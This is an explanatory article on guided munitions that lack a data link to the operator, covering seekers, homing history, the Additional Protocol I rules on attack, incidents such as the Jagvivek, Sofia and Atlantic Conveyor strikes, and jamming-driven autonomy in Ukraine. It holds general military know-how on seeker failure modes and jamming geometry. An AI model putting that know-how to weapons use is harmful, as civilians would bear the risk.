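# Fire-and-forget munitions that need no data link to the operator: how they work and what the law makes of them

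## Guided munitions, data links and the rules on attack

A munition is the part of a weapon that an attack uses up, such as a missile, torpedo, bomb or one-way attack drone. A guided munition can correct its course after launch. Some guided munitions depend on an operator for those corrections. The operator sends them over a data link, which is a radio, satellite, wire or fibre connection that carries sensor data back to the operator and commands out to the munition. Fire-and-forget munitions are guided munitions that need no guidance from the operator after launch. Most of them carry a seeker, which uses a sensor and a processor to detect a target and follow it, for example by its heat, radar echo or sound.

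"Fire-and-forget" describes what a munition needs, which is slightly different from what it can accept. Some munitions that can finish an attack alone also have a link, so that the operator may step in. And some munitions have no radio link yet still tie the operator down: a laser-guided bomb follows a spot of laser light that somebody has to hold on the target until impact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress on autonomous weapons, puts laser-guided and wire-guided munitions among those that an operator guides manually. It classes fire-and-forget missiles as "semi-autonomous", because a person has picked the target and the missile only delivers the attack. (US policy keeps the word "autonomous" for weapons that can select targets themselves.)

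A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can wait or search over an area before it strikes. Many have a data link to the operator throughout the flight, but some can work without one.

### One attack from detection to impact

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck parked on a road outside a village. US joint targeting doctrine (Department of Defense, 2018) divides such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

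In the "find" step, a sensor detects something, perhaps a surveillance drone's camera or a receiver that picks up radar signals. Staff then decide whether to examine the object more closely, disregard it, add it to a list of things that forces must not strike, or keep watching until they can tell. No munition is in the air yet, every decision is still open, and the only links in use connect the sensors to the people reading them.

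Operators identify the truck in the "fix" step, when they turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The doctrine calls the result positive identification, which can be based on the truck's appearance, its emissions, or whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe query. Someone must then keep watching the truck. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix it again, and possibly find it again, since a truck seen on the same road an hour later may be a different one.

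Then people select the target, such as a particular truck or a specific group of vehicles. In the US procedure, staff check the choice against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate the collateral damage, the harm that each suitable weapon would probably do to civilians and civilian property. An authorized person approves the attack.

At launch, the crew give the munition a set of coordinates, a radar measurement of the target's position and speed, or an infrared image. With some missiles, the seeker locks on to a target while the missile is still on its launcher, so the crew can check that it is the right one. Until release, they can change the target, the weapon or the timing, or cancel the attack. After release, a munition without a data link relies only on what the crew gave it and what its own sensors detect.

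A data link makes the largest difference in midcourse flight, the stretch between launch and the target area. *Flight demonstrations set stage for Weapon Data Network* (Hansen, 2006) reported on US trials of a common message format for weapons in flight. Messages to the weapon could update the target's position, assign a new target or order an abort. The weapon sent back its status and an indication of its hit, by text or video. The trials used simulated releases, so they tested the messages and radios rather than live attacks.

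The Tomahawk, a US cruise missile fired from ships and submarines, exists in versions with and without this kind of control. The U.S. Naval Institute (2005) described the earlier generation as fire-and-forget, though it could abort its own mission under certain conditions. A munition can therefore call off an attack without an operator, but only for reasons that someone foresaw and wrote into its software. The Block IV version, which entered the fleet in 2004, added a two-way satellite link. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Naval Air Systems Command, the operator can send the missile to any of 15 alternative targets stored on board or to any other GPS position. The missile can also circle over an area while it waits for a target, and its camera can send back information on bomb damage. FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, put its range at about 1,850 kilometres.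 Flying that far at high subsonic speed takes around two hours, during which conditions at the target can change.

The same magazine reported doubts about whether such links would work reliably beyond the line of sight, at a time when the US Air Force wanted them on all its future long-range weapons. Designers who add a link therefore have to decide what the munition does if the link fails. It might abort, carry on to the chosen target, or look for a target itself.

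Terminal guidance begins when the munition follows the target itself. At this stage, a data link sends the operator the picture from the seeker or camera, and sends the munition small corrections or the order to break off. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that weighs 75 pounds and flies for 40 to 45 minutes, works this way. After a live-fire exercise in Texas, a US soldier said its operator "can adjust right up until impact" (Ashley, 2025, *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live-Fire Exercise*). The operator can also call off the strike in mid-flight. According to the trade publication Army Recognition, on-board processing in a newer model, the Switchblade 400, helps to classify and track the target when jamming degrades the connection, but the operator still authorises the final attack and can abort it.

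Loitering munitions also change the usual order of the steps. The Switchblade operator identifies and selects a target through the munition's own cameras, so launch can come before target selection and even before detection. This makes little difference to who decides if the data link works, but without a link the munition must make any selection that remains after launch.

In the last step, "assess", the attacking force checks whether the weapon hit and what it did. A munition with a data link may send a picture from its final seconds. After a fire-and-forget strike, the force either checks by other means or does not check at all.

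Seeing the target after launch and being able to stop the munition are separate abilities. Under US doctrine, the engaging force keeps checking the identity of what it is attacking throughout the engagement, in case a change on the ground affects the decision. If the munition has no link, the operator of a second drone overhead can still make those checks but cannot stop the munition. An operator who has a command link but no picture of the target could stop the munition, but would have no reason to do so.

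### Homing weapons of the Second World War

Munitions that steer themselves to a target without a data link have existed for more than eighty years, and the first were torpedoes. By the early twentieth century, torpedoes ran far enough that a small error in aim meant a miss, and naval engineers began to discuss a torpedo that would correct its own course. Serious work began only once the electronics of the mid-1930s were available, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, an instalment of a torpedo history. Germany and the United States both had acoustic homing torpedoes in service in 1943.

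The American torpedo was the Mark 24, nicknamed FIDO, which the US Navy classified as a mine to hide what it was. Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer, described its history in the journal of the Naval Submarine League. An aircraft dropped it near a submarine, and it ran in a preset circle until the underwater microphones on each side of its nose picked up propeller noise. It then steered according to the angle the sound came from. Its battery lasted ten minutes, enough to travel about 4,000 yards at its speed of 12 knots. During that time nobody could call it back, and the aircraft's crew could not tell what its microphones were picking up.

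In one early test, the torpedo turned at once towards a distant fishing boat and disappeared. A fisherman found it on the seabed after the war. It had worked as designed, since a fishing boat also has a propeller. A homing torpedo could also miss its intended target. The US Naval History and Heritage Command records that an American aircraft attacked the German submarine U-66 with two depth bombs and a FIDO, and that the FIDO missed.

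The German torpedo homed in on surface ships by the same means. A torpedo's own noise rises quickly with its speed and drowns out the target, so an acoustic torpedo generally has to run slower than an ordinary one. A wartime US analysis, hosted on ibiblio, concluded after some revisions that a ship making 20 knots could outrun it, but many ships were too slow to do so.

The Bat, a US Navy glide bomb, did the same job from the air with radar. After a patrol aircraft released it from more than 4,600 metres, it sent out radar pulses and homed on the echoes from a ship. Its radar fed the autopilot's motors, which moved the control surfaces on the wings, according to Smithsonian Magazine. NIST, the US standards institute whose predecessor built the Bat, calls it the first fully automated guided missile used in combat. The Navy first used it in combat on 23 April 1945, when a squadron launched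 two against shipping in Balikpapan Harbour in Borneo, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *23 Apr 1945*. Bats sank several Japanese freighters and coastal vessels before the war ended.

The choice between a data link and no link is just as old. *From World War II to Drone Wars* (2025), a history of early American guided weapons, describes the Bat alongside the GB-4, a 2,000-pound glide bomb that the United States tested in 1944. A television camera in the GB-4's nose sent live pictures to an operator in the launching aircraft.

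Munitions with neither a link nor a seeker are older still and far more common. Rifle bullets and artillery shells have no connection to the person who fired them, and a gunner who sees a child run into the target area while a shell is in the air can do nothing about it. If lacking a link made a weapon unlawful, nearly every weapon in history would be unlawful. But a shell goes more or less where the gunner aimed it, and the gunner can know beforehand what is there, whereas a FIDO goes to whatever its sensor accepts within the area it can reach.

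### Four duties in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the treaty and customary rules on how the parties to a war may fight. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It contains no rule about data links. Four of its duties matter most for a munition that nobody can call back. The wording below follows the United Nations' published text.

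Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change. A barn may be a lawful target while it holds a rocket launcher, but not after the launcher has been removed. The Protocol also forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

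Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol sets no ratio. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Article 57 lists the precautions required in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Algeria,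 in a declaration reproduced in WIPO's collection of treaty texts, interprets "feasible" as what the circumstances, information and means available at the time allow. For operations at sea or in the air, the article separately requires "all reasonable precautions".

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine, well before taking it into battle, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

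The Protocol entered into force on 7 December 1978 (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*). By June 2025 it had 175 parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed (Wikipedia, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*). States outside the treaty, including the United States, still accept parts of it as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and binds them without a signature. Under US targeting doctrine, for instance, commanders apply proportionality as a principle of the law of war. Which parts count as custom, and in what exact form, remains open to argument.

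Suppose a bus stops next to the radar truck a minute after launch. An operator with a data link and a live picture can see the bus and turn the munition away. With a drone overhead but no link, the operator can see the bus but can't do anything about it. With neither, the operator finds out afterwards or never does. An artillery shell would also have hit both the truck and the bus, and most lawyers would start by asking what the gunner knew when firing. It is much less clear whether that approach is enough for a munition that flies for an hour or searches for the truck on its own. What changes, in law and in responsibility, when nobody can see or stop the munition after launch?

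## How a munition finds its target without a data link

How much an operator gives up by having no data link depends on what they decided before launch. The Javelin missile and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, are both fire-and-forget. A soldier who fires a Javelin at a tank has already chosen that tank, so the missile's seeker only has to follow it. A crew may launch a Harpy without knowing where any target is, so its seeker has to find one.

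### Lock-on before launch

The Javelin is an American shoulder-fired missile with a range of 2,500 metres, used mainly against armoured vehicles, according to *Javelin Antitank Missile System*, a report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E). Its infrared seeker forms an image from the heat that objects give off. The gunner views the scene through a reusable sight, the command launch unit, and places a cursor over the target. The unit then sends a lock-on signal to the missile while the missile is still in its tube, according to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

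After launch, the seeker has to find the same object in each new image so that the missile can steer towards it. This is hard because the missile climbs in an arc and comes down from above, where armour is weakest, so the tank grows and changes shape in the picture. The seeker doesn't have to identify the object as a tank or determine which army owns it, because the gunner has already done both by looking.

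Lockheed Martin notes that the gunner can take cover or reload once the missile has left. If the gunner has chosen the wrong vehicle, the missile will hit that vehicle. The scene can also change after launch, but a flight of 2,500 metres lasts well under a minute, which leaves little time for that.

### Flying to a position and then searching

Lock-on before launch only works if the seeker can detect the target from the launcher. A ship 75 kilometres away is over the horizon for another ship, and an aircraft that flew close enough for a lock would come within reach of the target's defences. Anti-ship missiles such as the American Harpoon and the French Exocet can therefore lock on after launch. The crew give the missile the target's position, and it flies there by inertial navigation, which needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and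 a computer uses these measurements to calculate how far and in which direction the missile has travelled.

The missile switches on its own radar near the ship's expected position and homes on an echo, as the Bat did in 1945. The echo gives the ship's distance and direction. The echo's strength depends on the ship's size and angle, since a ship usually reflects far more radar energy from its side than from its bow. A simple echo does not reveal who owns the ship or what it carries.

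### The acquisition basket

The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker, once switched on, can detect and accept a target. It has to be large enough to include the target wherever it has moved since launch, but the larger it is, the more likely it is to include a third party's ship.

A crew fires at a ship 75 kilometres away. The missile flies at 300 metres per second, so it needs 75,000 ÷ 300 = 250 seconds to get there. The ship moves at 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, and may turn in any direction. By the time the missile arrives, the ship may be up to 15 × 250 = 3,750 metres from where it was at launch. The missile therefore has to search a circle with a radius of 3.75 kilometres:

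π × 3.75² ≈ 44 square kilometres

If other vessels are scattered at random, independently of each other and of the target, with an average of 0.02 per square kilometre, the circle contains 44.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is then e^(−0.88), or about 41%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 59%.

Suppose instead that the missile receives a new position for the ship 30 seconds before its seeker switches on. The ship can move only 450 metres in that time, so the area shrinks to about 0.64 square kilometres. The chance that another vessel is inside it falls to about 1.3%.

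The table also includes a shot from half the distance. Its last column gives the chance of hitting the wrong vessel if the seeker picked one of the vessels in the circle at random.

| Case | Time the ship has to move | Search area | At least one other vessel inside | Wrong vessel, if picked at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fired from 75 km, no update | 250 s | 44 km² | 59% | 34% |
| Fired from 37.5 km, no update | 125 s | 11 km² | 20% | 10% |
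| Update 30 s before the seeker switches on | 30 s | 0.64 km² | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The area grows with the square of the flight time, so halving that time, either by doubling the missile's speed or by halving the distance, cuts the area to a quarter. The late update shrinks the area far more, but the missile can only receive it over a data link. Without a link, the crew would have to fire from 9 kilometres to get an equally small circle.

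Real seekers use a rule to choose among echoes. A designer might program the seeker to select the largest echo, or the one nearest the target's predicted position. This helps if the rule suits the situation, but a seeker that selects the largest echo may hit a tanker if that is the largest ship in the search area.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that ships are scattered at random. Ships follow lanes, fishing boats gather in fleets, and merchant captains avoid a battle if they know about it. At five times the density, which is plausible in a shipping lane, the chance of another vessel in the larger circle would be about 99%. In other respects the example is too pessimistic, because most ships hold a steady course for four minutes and a crew can aim ahead of them. It may also overstate the benefit of the update, because the crew may be unable to keep the seeker's beam within 0.64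 square kilometres.

In December 1988, during peacetime, a US Navy fighter off Hawaii fired a Harpoon missile with no explosive warhead at a target hulk. The missile instead hit an Indian freighter, the Jagvivek, and killed one of the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the pilot launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships, and it travelled at 684 miles per hour (about 306 metres per second). The Navy said that the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker to "guide on it instead of the original target" (Deseret News, *Navy Missile Accidentally Hits Indian Merchant Ship, Killing 1*, 1988).

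The Navy also said that the freighter had entered waters closed for missile practice. The captain answered that he was on a course the Navy had given him, and that 40 minutes before the hit the missile range had told him he was clear of the danger area. Whoever was right, the seeker locked on to a working merchant ship instead of an empty hulk, so the freighter's safety depended entirely on people keeping it out of the area the seeker searched.

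### Searching an area for a type of target

On land, buildings, trees and rocks also return echoes, so a radar seeker needs a sharper picture than it does at sea. Brimstone, a British air-launched anti-vehicle missile, uses millimetre-wave radar for this. The very short waves give a narrow beam and fine detail from an antenna small enough to fit in a missile, and they pass through smoke and dust. Rain, sleet and fog weaken them more than they weaken longer radar waves, according to the trade website Army Technology.

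Aircrew can use the missile with more or less human guidance. The manufacturer, MBDA (2025), lists three modes: laser guidance, laser and radar together, and fire-and-forget attack on several targets at once. CSIS, a US think tank, describes two ways to launch the original, radar-only version. In direct mode, the pilot designates a target before releasing the missile. In indirect mode, used when the targets are out of the aircraft's sight, the crew program the missile to search a specific area, or "kill box". Its software then evaluates the radar images, identifies vehicles and directs the missile at one of them.

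In indirect mode, the crew choose an area and a type of target, and the missile selects the individual vehicle. According to Army Technology, the crew can set the missile to start searching only after it has passed a given point, so that it flies safely over friendly troops, and to stop searching beyond the far edge of the area. They can also set it to attack armoured vehicles but ignore houses and cars, or to attack only objects with a particular radar signature, such as patrol boats. If they fire several missiles at a column of tanks, the software reduces the chance that two missiles will hit the same tank. The missile also has a programmable self-destruct mechanism.

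These limits work well if the area contains only what the crew expects. Suppose a kill box holds six enemy tanks, plus a seventh that friendly troops have captured and are towing away. The munition cannot distinguish the seventh from the others by radar signature, so those troops are protected only if somebody knows where they are and draws the box elsewhere.

Designers conceived Brimstone during the Cold War to attack armoured formations, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. The missile could search for vehicles by itself, and in such a war a search area behind the front might have contained little except tanks. The Royal Air Force later fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, where an area of the same size could contain many civilians. To reduce the risk of collateral damage, it asked for the urgent addition of a laser seeker, which would put a "man-in-the-loop" by letting a person point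 out the target. CSIS dates the request to 2007 and Army Technology to May 2008.

CSIS reports that more than 98% of the Brimstones that Britain fired in Libya in 2011 hit. The figure does not separate laser-guided shots from radar searches, so it is weak evidence of how well the missile picks out vehicles on its own.

Sensor-fuzed submunitions apply the same idea to a much smaller patch of ground. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions above the target area. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground. If they detect something that matches a vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug down through the roof. Otherwise, it destroys itself.

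Damocles, an air-launched weapon proposed when Brimstone was still in early development, would have used submunitions that found their own targets, according to the British defence website Think Defence (2022). The German arms company Rheinmetall based the submunitions on an artillery design. A parachute would have slowed each one's descent while an infrared sensor searched for vehicles.

Gunners firing these shells choose which patch of ground to attack, and the sensors then select a vehicle within it. The search lasts only as long as the fall, so the situation has little time to change during the search. But the gunners are usually many kilometres away and depend on someone else's report that the vehicles there are military.

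### Homing on a radar's own signal

An air-defence radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. An anti-radiation missile has a seeker that only receives, and it steers towards the source of the signal. The earliest known weapon of this kind was a variant of a German glide bomb from the Second World War. The best-known today is probably the American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile). In a typical attack, the aircraft detects a hostile radar, the crew select it, and the missile follows its signal to the source. Such missiles can also target jammers and even communications radios.

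A seeker can identify a radar better from its transmission than from an echo, because different types of radar transmit recognisably different signals. It can therefore distinguish an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport, provided that its stored descriptions are right. But it cannot detect what is around the antenna, because the radar truck outside the village would transmit the same signal with a bus parked next to it.

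The radar's operators can defend themselves by switching it off, which leaves a missile in flight with no signal to follow. A missile that has stored the radar's position can still fly to that point, but a truck-mounted radar may have moved by then.

Harpy can wait for an enemy radar to transmit. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes a munition that "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets". It takes off from a canister on land or on a ship, can loiter for an extended time, and dives steeply on a radar that it detects. An air-defence crew can keep its radar silent for as long as a Harpy might be overhead, but the radar cannot guide missiles at aircraft during that time. That may be all the attacker needs, and IAI advertises Harpy as a way of opening a "safe corridor" through enemy airspace.

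Crews can launch a Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", according to IAI. They set the search area, the length of time and the kinds of signal that count as hostile. The munition then selects the particular radar to attack, which may be one nobody on the launching side knew about. IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous", a label that governments define in different ways.

By contrast, the company's Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, combines radar-signal detection with a camera and gives operators video and control up to the last moment, as Shephard's *IAI launches Mini Harpy loitering munition* (2019) reported.

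### Following an object in a video picture

Many small drones carry few sensors besides a camera. The operator flies by video and marks an object on the screen, and software follows that object from frame to frame. If the link fails during the approach, the drone can continue towards the marked object. The Javelin works on the same principle, but its gunner locks on before launch, while a drone operator can lock on seconds before impact. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, although people piloted them until the final dive.

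Tracking software follows whatever the operator marked, whether that is a tank or a haystack. Recognition software instead compares the picture with the kinds of object its developers trained it on, and labels the parts that look like, for instance, a tank. A drone with recognition software may be able to find its target again after losing it behind a row of trees. The software may also let the drone attack a vehicle that no operator marked.

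Just Security describes drones in Ukraine's war with Russia that differ in whether an operator selects the target. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators made the final selection on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator.

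Such descriptions do not show how often the software is right. Just Security gives no hit rates or false recognition rates for any of these drones, and armed forces keep many such results secret even for older weapons. DOT&E, for example, issued its 2024 report on the Javelin with a classified annex. The 2025 test that the report describes was a simulated cyberattack on the new launch unit, not a test of whether a seeker follows the right object.

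The likely errors follow from the method. A camera needs light and contrast. A vehicle several kilometres away covers only a few pixels, which may match a lorry as well as a rocket launcher. Recognition software works best on scenes that resemble its training pictures, so snow, camouflage netting or an unusual angle can change the result. A successful demonstration against a lone tank in a field is therefore weak evidence that the munition will identify targets correctly on a road full of farm traffic.

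### How seekers fail

A decoy is a false target that fits the seeker's criteria better than the real one. Warships fire chaff, clouds of small strips that return a strong radar echo. On 30 May 1982, during the Falklands War between Argentina and Britain, an Argentine aircraft released an Exocet missile about 20 miles from two British carriers. The missile's radar picked up a frigate, HMS Avenger, instead of a carrier, but a cloud of chaff then drew the missile away and it fell into the sea, according to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*.

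Wrong classification means the seeker accepts the wrong kind of object, as the wartime FIDO torpedo did with a fishing boat. Engineers can reduce these errors by making the criteria stricter, but with the same sensor and software, the seeker will then generally reject more real targets, such as a tank with branches tied over it. How strict a force wants the criteria to be will depend on how many civilians it expects in the area and how badly it needs to hit the target.

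The intended target may also leave the basket before the seeker switches on. The missile may then hit something else in the basket, or be wasted if nothing else is there. A missile fired from too close can also miss, because the seeker needs time to acquire the target. CSIS reports that in trials of an improved Brimstone that ended in 2016, crews fired 11 missiles and one missed for this reason, at very short range.

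A seeker can lose a target that it was following correctly. Smoke or a building may hide the target, or the target may stop emitting. The munition can then continue to the last known position, search again, or fly on until something stops it. A new search carries the greatest risk of hitting an object that the operator never saw. Flying on can also be dangerous. In 1999, a munition that had lost its target flew on and hit a suburb of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital.

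### The missile that hit Sofia

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM wrecked a house on the edge of Sofia but hurt nobody. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said a jet had fired the missile in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to it. The radar then stopped transmitting, and the missile "strayed from its target".

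Reports differed over how certain this was. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reported that alliance officials were still investigating, while outside analysts speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then switched the radar off. The Independent wrote a week later that the authorities believed a Serb radar had deceived the missile in this way. The shutdown is fairly well supported, since NATO's spokesman gave it as the cause, but it is a guess that anybody intended the missile to land in Bulgaria.

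The reported distances also differ. CBS News put the suburb 40 miles from the border, and the Los Angeles Times put the house 30 miles from it. The Times also gave the missile's range as 30 miles in its article and 50 miles in the accompanying graphic. With a 30-mile range, the missile could barely have reached Sofia from Yugoslav airspace. Bulgarian officials said the NATO aircraft had entered Bulgarian airspace.

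The pilot had a specific military target that was threatening the aircraft at that moment. Once the radar stopped transmitting, the missile had no signal to follow, and nobody could steer it into an empty field. Bulgaria's interior minister said that the country would sue the pilot. In June, a British minister told Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the conflict began and that NATO had admitted to five of them (Hansard, 1999). The minister did not say how many were anti-radiation missiles.

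### The loss of Atlantic Conveyor

Five days before the attack in which Avenger used chaff, Argentine pilots who had set out to sink an aircraft carrier instead hit Atlantic Conveyor with two Exocets. The British government had requisitioned the container ship to carry helicopters and stores to the Falklands. Twelve people on board died, and ten helicopters were lost.

The website *Atlantic Conveyor* sets out a reconstruction by the researcher Gordon Brooks, who plotted the positions of the ships, aircraft and missiles and interviewed people who had made decisions that day. The two pilots flew in low and climbed twice to use their radar briefly. They saw one small echo with two large ones behind it. Brooks identifies the small echo as the frigate HMS Ambuscade and the large ones as the carrier HMS Hermes and Atlantic Conveyor. The pilots chose the largest echo, fed its position to the missiles,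 fired and turned for home.

The British had about three minutes to react. Hermes turned its bow towards the missiles to return the smallest possible echo, and both warships fired chaff. Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff, and its captain needed to turn the stern to the missiles because a magazine full of cluster bombs lay near the bow. The missiles were approaching from 310 degrees, so the right course was 130 degrees. Hermes instead ordered 040 degrees, which put the ship exactly side-on to them. Atlantic Conveyor had been heading 170 degrees, so a 40-degree turn to port would have brought it to 130. Somebody may have mistakenly passed on "40 degrees" as the course rather than the size of the turn.

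The Exocets switched on their radars about five miles from where the carrier Hermes had been at launch. They may have followed chaff at first, but on this account they discarded it and searched again. Hermes was now bow-on to them and a container ship was almost side-on, and the container ship returned the larger echo. Witnesses on Hermes saw the missiles head straight for the carrier and then veer away.

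The British government gave a simpler explanation. A minister told Parliament in April 1983 that the missiles had "failed to acquire a warship" and had locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, which was "at the edge of their search area" (Hansard, 1983). A secret Ministry of Defence paper, written a week after the attack, had credited Ambuscade with luring the missiles away with chaff before they found the merchant ship. In Brooks's account, by contrast, the chaff eventually failed and a mistaken turn drew the missiles away from Hermes.

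The ministry was judging its own ships, so its praise warrants some caution. Brooks had more evidence about the ships' positions, but some of it came from people recalling a few frantic minutes years later. The ministry and Brooks both inferred what the seekers detected.

Either way, the missiles' seekers made the final selection of ship after the pilots had left. Atlantic Conveyor was very probably a lawful target because it was carrying military helicopters and bombs to a war, but a neutral container ship of the same size, in the same place and at the same angle, would have returned much the same radar echo.

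## Why armed forces are removing the link: jamming and the war in Ukraine

A data link might have let the Argentine pilots steer their Exocets away from Atlantic Conveyor and back towards the carrier, but only if it had worked during the last few miles. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, links often fail at that stage, so both armies have fitted cheap drones with software that can finish an attack without the operator.

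Most of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an on-board camera. A basic FPV drone that carries explosives into its target depends on its link to the pilot more than most munitions do, because the pilot steers it by hand until impact.

### How a radio link fails

A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian forces use large jammers with their own generators to disrupt links across wide areas, and portable ones to protect a single valuable object within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. This account of Russian jamming comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers.

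A portable jammer can overpower a distant pilot's signal because it is much closer to the drone. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the noise arrives (10,000 ÷ 250)² = 1,600 times as strong as the commands. A drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 10 seconds to cover those last 250 metres. If it flies straight on, it may still hit a parked lorry, but a lorry driving at 15 metres per second will have moved 150 metres.

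Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming also frequently interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

Terrain can cut a link without any effort by the enemy. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth all block the signal. Over flat ground, two antennas can reach each other up to roughly this distance:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

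Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. A pilot whose antenna stands 2 metres above the ground will lose the link to a drone 20 kilometres away once it descends below about 12 metres. A 10-metre mast lowers that limit to about 3 metres, but the enemy can spot it more easily, and a row of trees near the target can still cut the link at a greater height. A drone has to descend to hit anything on the ground, so it tends to lose the link as it nears the target, when the pilot most needs it.

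Even a working link can be slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which the same lorry would move 30 to 45 metres.

Transmitting also reveals the transmitter's position. An enemy with receivers in two places can take a bearing from each and locate the transmitter where the lines cross. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes how Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, attacks the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone teams rely on.

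A satellite link works beyond the horizon, but it depends on a network that the army may not control. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that disruptions to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress in intercepting jet-powered drones.

Each manually flown drone also occupies a pilot from launch to impact, and good pilots are scarce. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace people in direct combat.

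### The operator marks a target and the drone flies the last stretch

The usual remedy for jamming lets the pilot choose the target. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot flies to the target area, finds a target on the video, checks it in an enlarged picture and locks on. The drone then follows the marked point and dives on it without further commands. If the link survives, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards a tank's thinner armour.

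According to CSIS, the range at which such software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A pilot can therefore lock on well outside a portable jammer's reach. At 25 metres per second the drone covers that kilometre in 40 seconds, and it may lose its link only for the last 10. Nobody can stop the drone during those 10 seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

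Wide-area jamming is a harder problem, because it may cut the link before the pilot has seen any target. The VGI-9 has a setting that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed zone and the pilot can take over again. The setting doesn't help if the target is inside the zone.

Russia uses the same division of labour in the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made largely of foam and plywood. Bondar writes that once the operator has locked on, the drone's computer follows a moving object that contrasts with its background and continues the attack if the signal disappears. The computer does not identify the object. Early Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian loitering munition. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets.

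Manufacturers sometimes exaggerate what their munitions can do without an operator. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, advertises target recognition by neural networks and credits the munition with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told Bondar that the munition's flight path looked more like one controlled by a person.

Last-stretch guidance has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Neither side was yet using AI drones at scale in June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the guidance had been in large-scale use on short-range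 FPV drones since 2025. Since spring 2026, Ukraine had also used the guidance on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

People still choose most of the targets. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that pilots fly the drones by hand until software takes over the final approach. In October, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that the decision to attack remains with people (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026).

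### How much the guidance improves hit rates

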